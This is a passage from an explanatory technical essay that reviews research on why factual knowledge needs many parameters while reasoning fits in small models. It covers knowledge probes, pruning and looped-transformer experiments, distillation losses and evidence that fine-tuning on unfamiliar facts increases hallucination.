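Li designed the Incompressible Knowledge Probes to answer that question. They are 1,400 short questions whose answers a model can't work out, such as the year a certain museum opened. The largest group, 557 questions, comes from the database Wikidata. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the easier questions. Li removed questions whose answers follow from a rule, such as those about the systematic names of chemical elements.

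The questions are divided into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. Li sorted them by testing six models of increasing size, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model, with 32 billion parameters, answers it correctly but the second, with 7 billion, doesn't. Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions as probably ambiguous because a smaller model answered them correctly and a larger one didn't. A later check removed 89 more, mostly because several people or places shared a name. A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers.

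Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Size alone explained 91% of the variation (R² = 0.910). On this trend, a model the size of DeepSeek V3.2 should score about 37 points higher than one the size of VibeThinker-3B, although the two tie on AIME 2026.

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the set, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained only 41%. This is consistent with the capacity experiments that used invented people.

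The way Li chose the questions probably makes the fit look somewhat better than it is. Li threw out questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, which builds some relation between size and score into the test. Five of the six ladder models are also among the 93. Leaving out one model at a time barely changes the fit, but this doesn't remove the bias from selecting the questions. SimpleQA is an independent check because OpenAI chose its questions without such a ladder. Size explains 90% of the variation there too, although Li found published scores for only ten suitable models.

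Li tested whether factual knowledge follows the Densing Law by estimating how much factual scores rose per month among models of equal size, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Li assumed, from a later version of the law, that the parameters needed for a given score halve every 3.5 months. At that rate, scores should have risen by 0.0129 a month, or about 15 percentage points a year. They rose by 0.0013 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. At the top of that interval, the parameters needed for a given factual score would fall by a factor of 1.8 a year, compared with about 11 under the law.

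Li ran the same analysis on scores that developers had published for four other tests:

| Test | Models | Variation explained by size | Gain per month at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 69% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 1.99 points |

In the table, GPQA scores rose by about 24 points a year without any growth in model size, so GPQA is a poor measure of stored facts. Li's analysis detected this rapid progress, so it would probably have detected rapid progress on facts too if there had been any, even though it tracks the average of all models. The Densing Law describes the densest model at each date, which might improve faster than the average.

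Refusals are a more serious problem, because Li's scoring treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. The older model declined 15% of fifth-tier questions and the newer one 85%, so the drop in score probably overstates any loss of knowledge. If developers in general have trained newer models to decline more often, the flat trend could hide some growth in knowledge. The effect should be smaller than in this example, because the trend is based on open-weight models, which don't include Anthropic's. Still, Li suspects that refusals lowered the score of at least one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but scores like a model with 18 billion.

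An earlier version of the study subtracted points for wrong answers. Two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the size estimates for commercial models depended heavily on this penalty, and that Li's code didn't score the tiers as the paper described. Li then dropped the penalty. The relation between size and score holds with or without it, and R² changed by at most 0.03 across the penalties Li tried.

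Li concludes from the flat trend that facts don't compress. That can't be the whole explanation, because released models could learn more facts without adding parameters. The trend is more likely flat because rare facts appear about as rarely in training as they did in 2023, while developers have focused on the skills that popular tests measure. If so, the trend reflects how developers have trained their models so far, and a developer could exceed it by repeating more facts more often in training.

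The smaller of two models from the American company Thinking Machines does slightly better on a test of reasoning but much worse on a test of facts. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling Small, with 276 billion parameters, scores 89% on GPQA Diamond, while the older Inkling, more than three times as large, scores 87%. On SimpleQA Verified, Inkling Small answers 20.6% of questions correctly, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), while the larger model answers 43.9% correctly, according to the company's *Inkling Model Card*.

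### Changing the size and keeping the rest

Released models differ in training data and methods as well as size, so experiments that change one thing at a time show more clearly what parameters contribute.

A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, looked for the best split at nine budgets, using models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They judged each model by the probability it gave to the right answers in 19 datasets. Compared with the best split for text in general, models did better on factual questions with more parameters and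 on code with more text.

The difference might have arisen because the training text was 58% fact-rich documents and only 20% code. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the code share from about a tenth to more than four fifths at the smallest budget. Facts still needed more parameters than code when each made up the same share of its own mix, and the gap widened as that share grew. This is good evidence that the two differ in kind, but it comes from models that had not yet had any reasoning training. It also uses code as a stand-in for reasoning, which Roberts and colleagues considered too hard to define.

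Researchers can also prune a finished reasoning model, which means setting a share of its weights to zero. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) pruned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. They tested it on AIME, on logic problems from FOLIO, and on MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts in a row. The model had to answer the MuSiQue questions from memory.

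| Weights removed | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 78.8% | 13.0% |
| 30% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 14.0% |
| 40% | 56.7% | 73.9% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 26.7% | 70.9% | 6.0% |
| 60% | 0% | 65.0% | 0% |

Removing 40% of the weights cut the model's MuSiQue score by more than half but its AIME score by only a tenth. At 50% the AIME score collapsed too, so knowledge scores failed only one step earlier than scores on hard mathematics, while logic scores held up through much heavier pruning. The table shows single runs, and the drop on AIME from 63.3% to 56.7% is two problems out of 30. The order fits the hypothesis, but the margin is too small to be strong evidence by itself.

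Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of weights matters more for knowledge than for reasoning. They recommend quantization over pruning when a task needs facts, because quantization keeps every weight. Their 4-bit results support this, but one method of quantizing the same model to 3 bits cut its MuSiQue score from 13.3% to 4.7% and its AIME score from 65.6% to 46.7%. Storing facts seems to depend on the total amount of information the weights can hold, which both pruning and strong quantization reduce.

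The opposite experiment adds computation without adding storage. An ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers once. A looped transformer passes it through some of the layers several times, reusing the same weights. If a model needed only more computation to know more facts, looping would improve its factual scores as well as its reasoning.

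Thinking Machines released such a model in November 2026. Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters, and 12 of its 24 layers run three times for every token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). The company also trained a research version that can run with different numbers of passes. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports what happened as the passes increased:

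- Without writing out any reasoning, the model could handle problems that take a person 37 seconds at three passes, up from 16 seconds at one.
- Scores on a test of step-by-step reasoning kept rising up to ten passes, twice as many as in training.
- Scores on tests that require tracking information through long documents also rose.
- Scores on SimpleQA Verified and three other tests of factual knowledge did not.

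Inkling 2 Mini itself does about as well on AA-Omniscience, one of those factual tests, as other models with the same number of parameters. The research version is the best evidence here that reasoning and factual recall depend on different resources. It uses the same weights whether it runs one pass or three, so differences in training data or willingness to answer can't easily explain why only reasoning improves.

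### When each step needs a fact

Mathematics and programming are a narrow sample of reasoning. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to problems with checkable answers, and Raschka notes that VibeThinker-3B's published instructions recommend it only for mathematics, coding and science problems of that kind. These fields suit a small model because many of their problems can be solved with a few common facts. A solver can spend an hour on a competition problem and use only school algebra and a couple of well-known theorems.

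Reasoning in medicine, law and history depends on knowing many particular facts. A historian asking whether one official could have influenced another needs to know where both lived, when they held office and whom they knew, and can't derive any of this from a general method. Because reasoning well and knowing a lot are hard to separate in such fields, the finding that reasoning fits in few parameters may not carry over to them.

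Each step in answering a MuSiQue question requires a fact. The full DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, answered only 17% of the questions correctly from memory in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces solved 42% of the AIME problems and 72% of the logic problems, but had an exact-match score of zero on MuSiQue. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen version did better on AIME and logic but also scored zero on MuSiQue.

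Part of the reason is that the effect of missing facts compounds when a question requires several of them. Suppose a question requires three facts, and the gaps in a model's knowledge fall at random. A model that has stored 90% of the facts in a field will have all three 73% of the time, while one that has stored half will have all three only 12.5% of the time. The second model has stored a little over half as many facts as the first, but has everything it needs for only about a sixth as many of these questions. On the rest, it has to stop or guess at least one fact, however well it reasons about the others.

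## What a student learns from a teacher's reasoning traces

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned mathematics from R1's traces, but it answered no MuSiQue questions from memory. Such training would add few facts partly because of what it rewards and how rarely any one fact comes up in the traces.

### Three ways to train a student

The three main methods differ in which model writes the text and how much of the teacher's output the student receives. In the formulas below, *pₜ*(*a*) is the probability the teacher assigns to token *a* at position *t*, given the question and the text so far, and *qₜ*(*a*) is the student's probability for the same token.

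In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes a trace and the student learns to reproduce it. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \ln q_t(y_t)$$

where *yₜ* is the token that the teacher wrote at position *t*. If the student gave that token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.7, and if it gave it 1%, the loss is 4.6. The formula treats all tokens alike, whether they belong to a date, a calculation or the phrase "let me check". It requires only the teacher's text, so developers can use it with commercial models that hide their probabilities.

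The text shows only the tokens that the teacher chose. A second method also uses the probabilities of all the others, through the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$L_{\text{forward}} = \sum_t \sum_a p_t(a) \ln \frac{p_t(a)}{q_t(a)}$$

The inner sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal, and very large when the student gives a probability near zero to a token that is likely under the teacher. If the teacher gives 1931 and 1932 similar probabilities, one example shows this, whereas fine-tuning would need many samples. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists such information about the unchosen options as one of several competing explanations for why distillation works. The two methods reward the same predictions when averaged over enough of the teacher's writing, though, because the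 teacher writes each token about as often as its probability implies.

A student trained in either way has practised only on text that something else wrote. When it later writes its own answers, it has to continue from its own mistakes, and errors can build up. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) proposed this for language models, and recent versions typically use the reverse KL divergence:

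$$L_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_t \sum_a q_t(a) \ln \frac{q_t(a)}{p_t(a)}$$

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes a version of on-policy distillation in which each token the student writes receives a reward of ln *p* − ln *q*, where *p* is the probability the teacher gave that token and *q* is the probability the student gave it. The reward is +1.4 if the teacher gave the token 80% and the student gave it 20%, and −3.9 if the teacher gave it 1% and the student gave it 50%. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that developers can also use several specialist teachers and send each question to the one for its field.

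### When the student cannot match the teacher

The three methods lead to different results only when the student can't match its teacher exactly, for example because it lacks a fact.

Suppose a teacher knows when each of many lighthouses switched to electric light. There are ten possible years, and each is right for a tenth of the lighthouses. For any given lighthouse, the teacher gives 98.1% to the right year, 0.1% to each of the nine others and 1% to "I don't know". The student has stored none of the dates, so it has to give the same probabilities for every lighthouse. The best it can do under each loss is as follows:

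| Loss | Right year | Wrong year | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or forward KL | 9.9% | 89.1% | 1% |
| Reverse KL | 6.7% | 59.9% | 33.4% |

Forward KL leads the student to the average of the teacher's answers. The teacher names a year 99% of the time, so the student also names one, usually the wrong one. Reverse KL leads the student to a geometric average, which gives little weight to answers the teacher would almost never give. For 90% of the lighthouses, the teacher would almost never give any particular year, but it says "I don't know" 1% of the time for every lighthouse, so the student moves towards that answer.

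The benefit depends on the probability the teacher gives to "I don't know". If that were only 0.01%, the student would decline about 0.5% of the time. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum, but a real student may never try the better answer. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that reverse KL does little to directly teach a student options it doesn't explore. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* reports that whether forward or reverse KL works better depends on the task.

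On-policy scoring has another weakness with facts, because the teacher scores each token given everything the student has already written, including false statements. If the student invents a 1923 grant to the harbour board, the teacher can penalize the words that introduce the grant. But after those words, "so the conversion probably took place in 1924" is a reasonable continuation and may score well. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) includes a test in which the teacher is also given a correct solution, which should make it less likely to accept a mistake.

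### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

DeepSeek used the simplest of the three methods. To build the training set, it sampled several answers to each reasoning question from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. It also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This produced about 600,000 samples. About 200,000 more covered writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks. Some of these came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune an earlier model, V3.

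The last column in this table is calculated from the counts in *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Subject | Samples | Average tokens per sample | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing models on this set, going through it two or three times. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students started from Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and the others from general Qwen and Llama models.

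| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 (671 billion) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3% | 49.9% |

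The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, but did much worse on GPQA. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of distillation. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one.

### How often a fact comes up

The whole training set contains about 4.3 billion tokens. That is a lot for fine-tuning, but V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion, over 3,000 times as many. Most of the set is mathematics and code, which contain few facts about the world. The general and scientific samples total about 300 million tokens.

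Suppose these samples state one fact every 20 tokens, which is probably an overestimate for a mixture that includes poems and role-play. They would then contain 15 million factual statements. If no statement repeated another, they would cover at most one in a thousand of Wikidata's 15 billion facts, and three passes would give each of those facts three exposures. Lu and colleagues' models memorized almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 exposures, and Allen-Zhu and Li's needed 1,000 to reach full capacity.

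Those thresholds come from models trained specifically to store facts, and a student already pre-trained on much of the web might learn a new fact sooner. Some facts will also appear in the traces far more often than average. But these will mostly be well-known facts that the student learned in pre-training, such as the capital of France. A long-tail fact will typically not appear at all.

Mathematical techniques, by contrast, recur often in the training data. If a competition problem takes five standard results to solve, and there are 500 such results, then the 395,285 mathematics samples use each one about 4,000 times per pass on average. Habits such as checking one's work or trying another approach come up even more often, because a single long trace can contain dozens of instances.

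### The imitators of ChatGPT

Developers had tried to copy a stronger model's answers well before R1. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its output and reported that these models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

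About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual questions, general knowledge and programming, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. Starting from a larger model improved the results, but adding more imitation data didn't.

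In one example, ChatGPT and the imitator were asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both gave an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitator's was entirely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject would have had trouble telling them apart.

Gudibande and colleagues also trained a model on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions, a test based on Wikipedia. The model improved a lot on that test and came close to ChatGPT. It probably learned few of the tested facts from 6,000 examples. More likely, the training taught it to answer such questions briefly and directly, using facts it had already stored. If so, factual scores can rise after distillation without the student learning those facts from the teacher.

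These experiments are now mainly of historical interest as a judgment on distillation in general, because DeepSeek's students improved by a wide margin on hard tests. Their training set was nearly 30 times as large as the largest that Gudibande and colleagues used. It concentrated on a few subjects and showed the working as well as the answers, most of which DeepSeek could check before using them. The students also started from much better models. None of these changes gives a student many more chances to learn obscure facts, so the 2023 result on factual knowledge is likely to hold up better than the one on problem-solving.

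### Training on damaged traces

Deliberately damaging some of a teacher's traces before training helps show what a student learns from them. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 correct mathematics solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. They damaged the solutions in various ways and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version.

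Some changes affected the content of individual steps. One version replaced 70% of the digits with random ones, so a trace might contain 1 + 1 = 3. Another used only traces that had reached a wrong final answer. Other changes broke the connection between steps by shuffling them, deleting them or replacing them with steps from other problems.

The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests. The last column is calculated and shows what share of the improvement from undamaged traces remained.

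| Training traces | Average score | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2% | |
| Undamaged | 66.3% | 100% |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1% | 73% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% | 72% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | 64% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 16% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5% | none |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5% | none |

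(The paper's own table gives 56.7% for the original model, but the four scores beside it average 54.2%.)

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. This slightly overstates the result, since training on wrong answers removed about a quarter of the improvement and making some digits random removed about a third. When every digit was random, the score fell to 2.7%. But the order of the steps clearly mattered much more than whether each was true. Students trained on shuffled traces picked up words of reflection without learning their purpose, and began over 92% of their answers with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

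Part of the reason may be that the student already knew arithmetic. A few thousand false sums won't overturn what a 32-billion-parameter model has learned from a huge amount of correct mathematics. With a long-tail fact, the student has no such knowledge to contradict a false statement. The experiment didn't test this, because its traces contained mathematics and not facts about the world. It does show that a student can learn to argue well from examples whose individual claims are false, which is consistent with the worry about fluent fabrication.

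### Very small students

How easily a student learns to reason from a teacher depends on the student's size. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. They also compared teachers of different sizes. The table shows the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

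| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions than with long traces, and the two smallest did better with the weaker teacher. Training on one part long traces to four parts short solutions raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9, higher than with either alone.

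Missing knowledge may be part of the problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics lost much less from long traces than the general model of the same size. Li, Yue and colleagues suggest that a student needs some knowledge of a subject before it can follow an expert's reasoning about it.

The results don't establish a fixed limit on what small models can learn. Very small students can evidently learn to reason from long traces, but they need more examples and better preparation. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student started from a model specialised in mathematics, trained on about 100 times as many samples, and solved 28.9% of the AIME problems. VibeThinker-3B did far better. The testing method may also have exaggerated the gap. Li, Yue and colleagues had each model always pick its most probable next token, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this makes models that write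 long traces repeat themselves more.

### Fidelity

A student can score as well as its teacher without giving the same answers. If each gets 80 out of 100 questions right, they may still disagree on as many as 40. Fidelity is the degree to which they agree on individual inputs. Researchers measure it by the share of inputs on which both assign the highest probability to the same answer, or by the average KL divergence between their probability distributions.

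Fidelity to the teacher matters particularly for facts. A student can solve an equation correctly using a different method from its teacher's, but it has learned a date from the teacher only if it gives the same date.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found that fidelity is surprisingly hard to achieve. The researchers worked mainly with image classifiers. In one experiment, student and teacher had the same design and size, so the student had room to copy the teacher perfectly. The researchers also enlarged the training set with artificial images, but the two networks still agreed on fewer than 80% of new images. A much simpler network trained to recognise handwritten digits reached over 99% agreement with its teacher.

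Students didn't fully agree with their teachers even on the images used for distillation. With a smaller network, agreement was 79% after 300 passes and only 83% after 5,000. To find out why, Stanton and colleagues started some students part of the way towards the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way still ended up with a different solution, but those that started three eighths of the way reached nearly 100% agreement. A perfect copy was therefore possible, but ordinary training didn't produce it. A small language model faces the same difficulty and is also too small to copy its teacher perfectly.

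Part of the agreement also arises because two good models will often both be right, not because the student copied the teacher. When Stanton and colleagues compared a student with a teacher it had never learned from, the agreement was in many cases nearly as high as with its own teacher.

Later work is mixed on how much fidelity to the teacher matters for performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that students never fully matched their teachers, but those that came closer gained more from distillation. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation brought students' reasoning closer to the teacher's than plain fine-tuning did. But how closely their reasoning matched had little to do with how well they performed, which fits the idea that there are many good ways to solve a problem.

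Copying is harder when the teacher is much better than the student. Busbridge and colleagues trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to match a teacher's probabilities on ordinary web text. They found that the student's loss on new text follows a formula that can be shortened to

$$L_S = L_T + g \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

*L_T* is the teacher's loss, *N* the student's number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters in the brackets and exponents are constants fitted to the results. With unlimited parameters and data, the expression in brackets shrinks to zero and the student does as well as the teacher. The factor *g* depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have learned alone, and it grows as the teacher improves.

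A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the second. Beyond some point the increase outweighs the decrease, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student, which Busbridge and colleagues call the capacity gap. They also found that the KL divergence between student and teacher always increased with the teacher's ability. Rare facts are probably one cause, because a teacher that has learned a name or date gives it a high probability, which a student that hasn't learned it can't match. But the formula describes overall prediction and doesn't separate out facts.

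### What transfers cheaply

The teacher's style is the easiest thing for a student model to copy. In experiments with models trained to imitate ChatGPT, raters' approval levelled off quickly as the amount of training data increased.

Learning to write long, self-correcting traces takes little more. Li, Cao and colleagues raised their student's AIME score from 16.7% to 40.0% with 7,000 traces, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, in this case fewer than 5% of the total. Earlier research had found LoRA much weaker than full fine-tuning for teaching knowledge, but here it worked equally well, so they infer that learning to reason may not depend on acquiring much knowledge. The small number of weights doesn't prove this by itself, because 5% of 32 billion parameters could hold about 3 billion bits, enough for a great many facts. The better explanation for LoRA's success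 here is that the traces contain few facts.

Fine-tuning on a small set of traces seems to make better use of what the student can already do. On a set of olympiad problems, one trace from a fine-tuned student was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the original model. Llama-3.1-8B solved under 10% of these problems even with eight attempts each, and it gained little from fine-tuning on 17,000 traces. DeepSeek improved the same model much more, but used 800,000 samples. Transferring problem-solving ability that the student lacks therefore takes more training data than transferring the habit of reflection.

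A student can learn facts with little training only if the developer chooses them in advance. Teaching it 100,000 specialist facts with 100 exposures each, at 20 tokens per exposure, would take 200 million tokens. That is less than a twentieth of one pass through DeepSeek's training set. The same approach would need 30 trillion tokens for the 15 billion facts in Wikidata, about twice as many as V3's entire pre-training used.

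## How training teaches a model to guess

Distillation passes on few of the teacher's facts, but it passes on the teacher's way of stating them. Suppose a teacher has stored that the lighthouse at Port Ellery switched to electric light in 1931, and states this in a trace without hedging. The student never stored the date, but fine-tuning still raises the probability of every token in that sentence. The student can lower its loss in two ways. It can memorize 1931, which takes many exposures and helps with one question, or it can learn to answer questions about when something happened with a definite year, which helps with thousands of training examples. When a user later asks about a lighthouse that no trace mentioned, the memorized date doesn't help, but the student still gives a year because it has learned to answer such questions with one.

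The training sentence was true, and the teacher model had good grounds for it. The only reason it teaches the student model to guess is that the student lacks those grounds.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture on truthfulness that training a model on correct answers can teach it to make things up. His example, according to The Decoder, was a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. Training on the right answer teaches a model to report the title if it has stored it, but to make one up if it hasn't. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more often.

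### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture on a version of Google's PaLM 2 with short questions built from Wikidata. To find out which facts the model had already stored, they used ten different prompts to collect 170 of its answers to each question. They counted a fact as unknown if none of those answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each resulting model on questions that were in none of the sets.

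The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown facts barely changed accuracy. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the set, and the unknown facts had clearly lowered its accuracy on the test questions.

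| Facts in the training set | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 36% unknown (the natural mixture) | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| 50% unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

A simple formula fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. In a set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown facts lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from training, but by less (a coefficient of −3.0). Learning where obscure places are can therefore make a model worse at naming a company's founder.

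Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learned to give answers without grounds, but their measurements only partly support this. The model trained on the half-unknown set answered every test question at its peak accuracy and after 50 passes, so a greater readiness to guess can't explain its later drop in accuracy. It must have lost facts or access to them. In the model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on facts that the original model had reliably got right fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8%. That is a serious harm, but Schulman's argument is about questions that the model could never have answered.

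Another of their experiments, which is closer to his argument, replaced the answers to the unknown questions in the half-unknown set with "I don't know". At its peak, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it got 36% of the questions right, got 22% wrong and declined 41%, while the model trained on the true answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. The conditional fabrication rate fell from 100% to 35%, and accuracy fell by 7 points.

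Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the guessing itself. They propose that a model learns one "blind guess" for all the training questions it can't answer:

$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

*P* is a single set of answer probabilities, the same for every question, *sᵢ* is the training signal for question *i*, and *L* is the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. For example, the student with no stored lighthouse dates ended up with the average of its teacher's answers.

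To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, they were all B or C. Both resulting models favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards half B and half C.

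In a repeat of the test on TriviaQA, a model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar, while a model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions declined more of them. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions, and how often it declined was unrelated to whether it knew the answer. A developer who wants a student to decline when it doesn't know the answer therefore has to find out what that student doesn't know, because a teacher's traces reflect the gaps in the teacher's knowledge, not the student's.

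These experiments used short answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies that also found more hallucination in long-form writing after training on facts the model did not know.

### The same test on reasoning traces

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, checked the steps of a student's reasoning before and after distillation. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write two solutions to each of 10,178 medical exam questions, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these solutions for three passes, and tested it on 1,273 new questions. Kimi-K2.6 judged each step of the student's reasoning separately and was instructed to ignore tone.

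After distillation, the student's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1% when scored on the most common of 64 answers, and its calibration improved. But the share of its steps with a factual error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. Errors rose even on questions that the student answered correctly both before and after distillation, from 22.1% to 37.5%. In one of these answers, the distilled version confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it. Two clinicians labelled 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them, and each found a rise in errors of about 13 points.

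| Student | Teacher | Faulty steps before | Faulty steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 30.6% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.8% | 30.6% |

A knowledge mismatch would explain most of these results. A weaker teacher presumably states fewer things that the student doesn't know, and a larger student has fewer gaps. But the support is indirect, because Jiang and colleagues did not sort the teacher's claims by whether the student already knew them. Mistral-7B, an older and weaker model, also doesn't fit the explanation. It presumably had the most gaps and made far more errors than the other students before distillation, yet it made fewer errors afterward than before. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the problem appears only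 once a student is capable enough to imitate an expert's form.

Part of the rise came instead from traces in which the teacher had been shown the correct option and asked to reason towards it. These made up only 4.3% of the traces, but leaving them out reduced the rise by about a quarter, from 16.0 to 11.8 points, on a sample of 500 questions.

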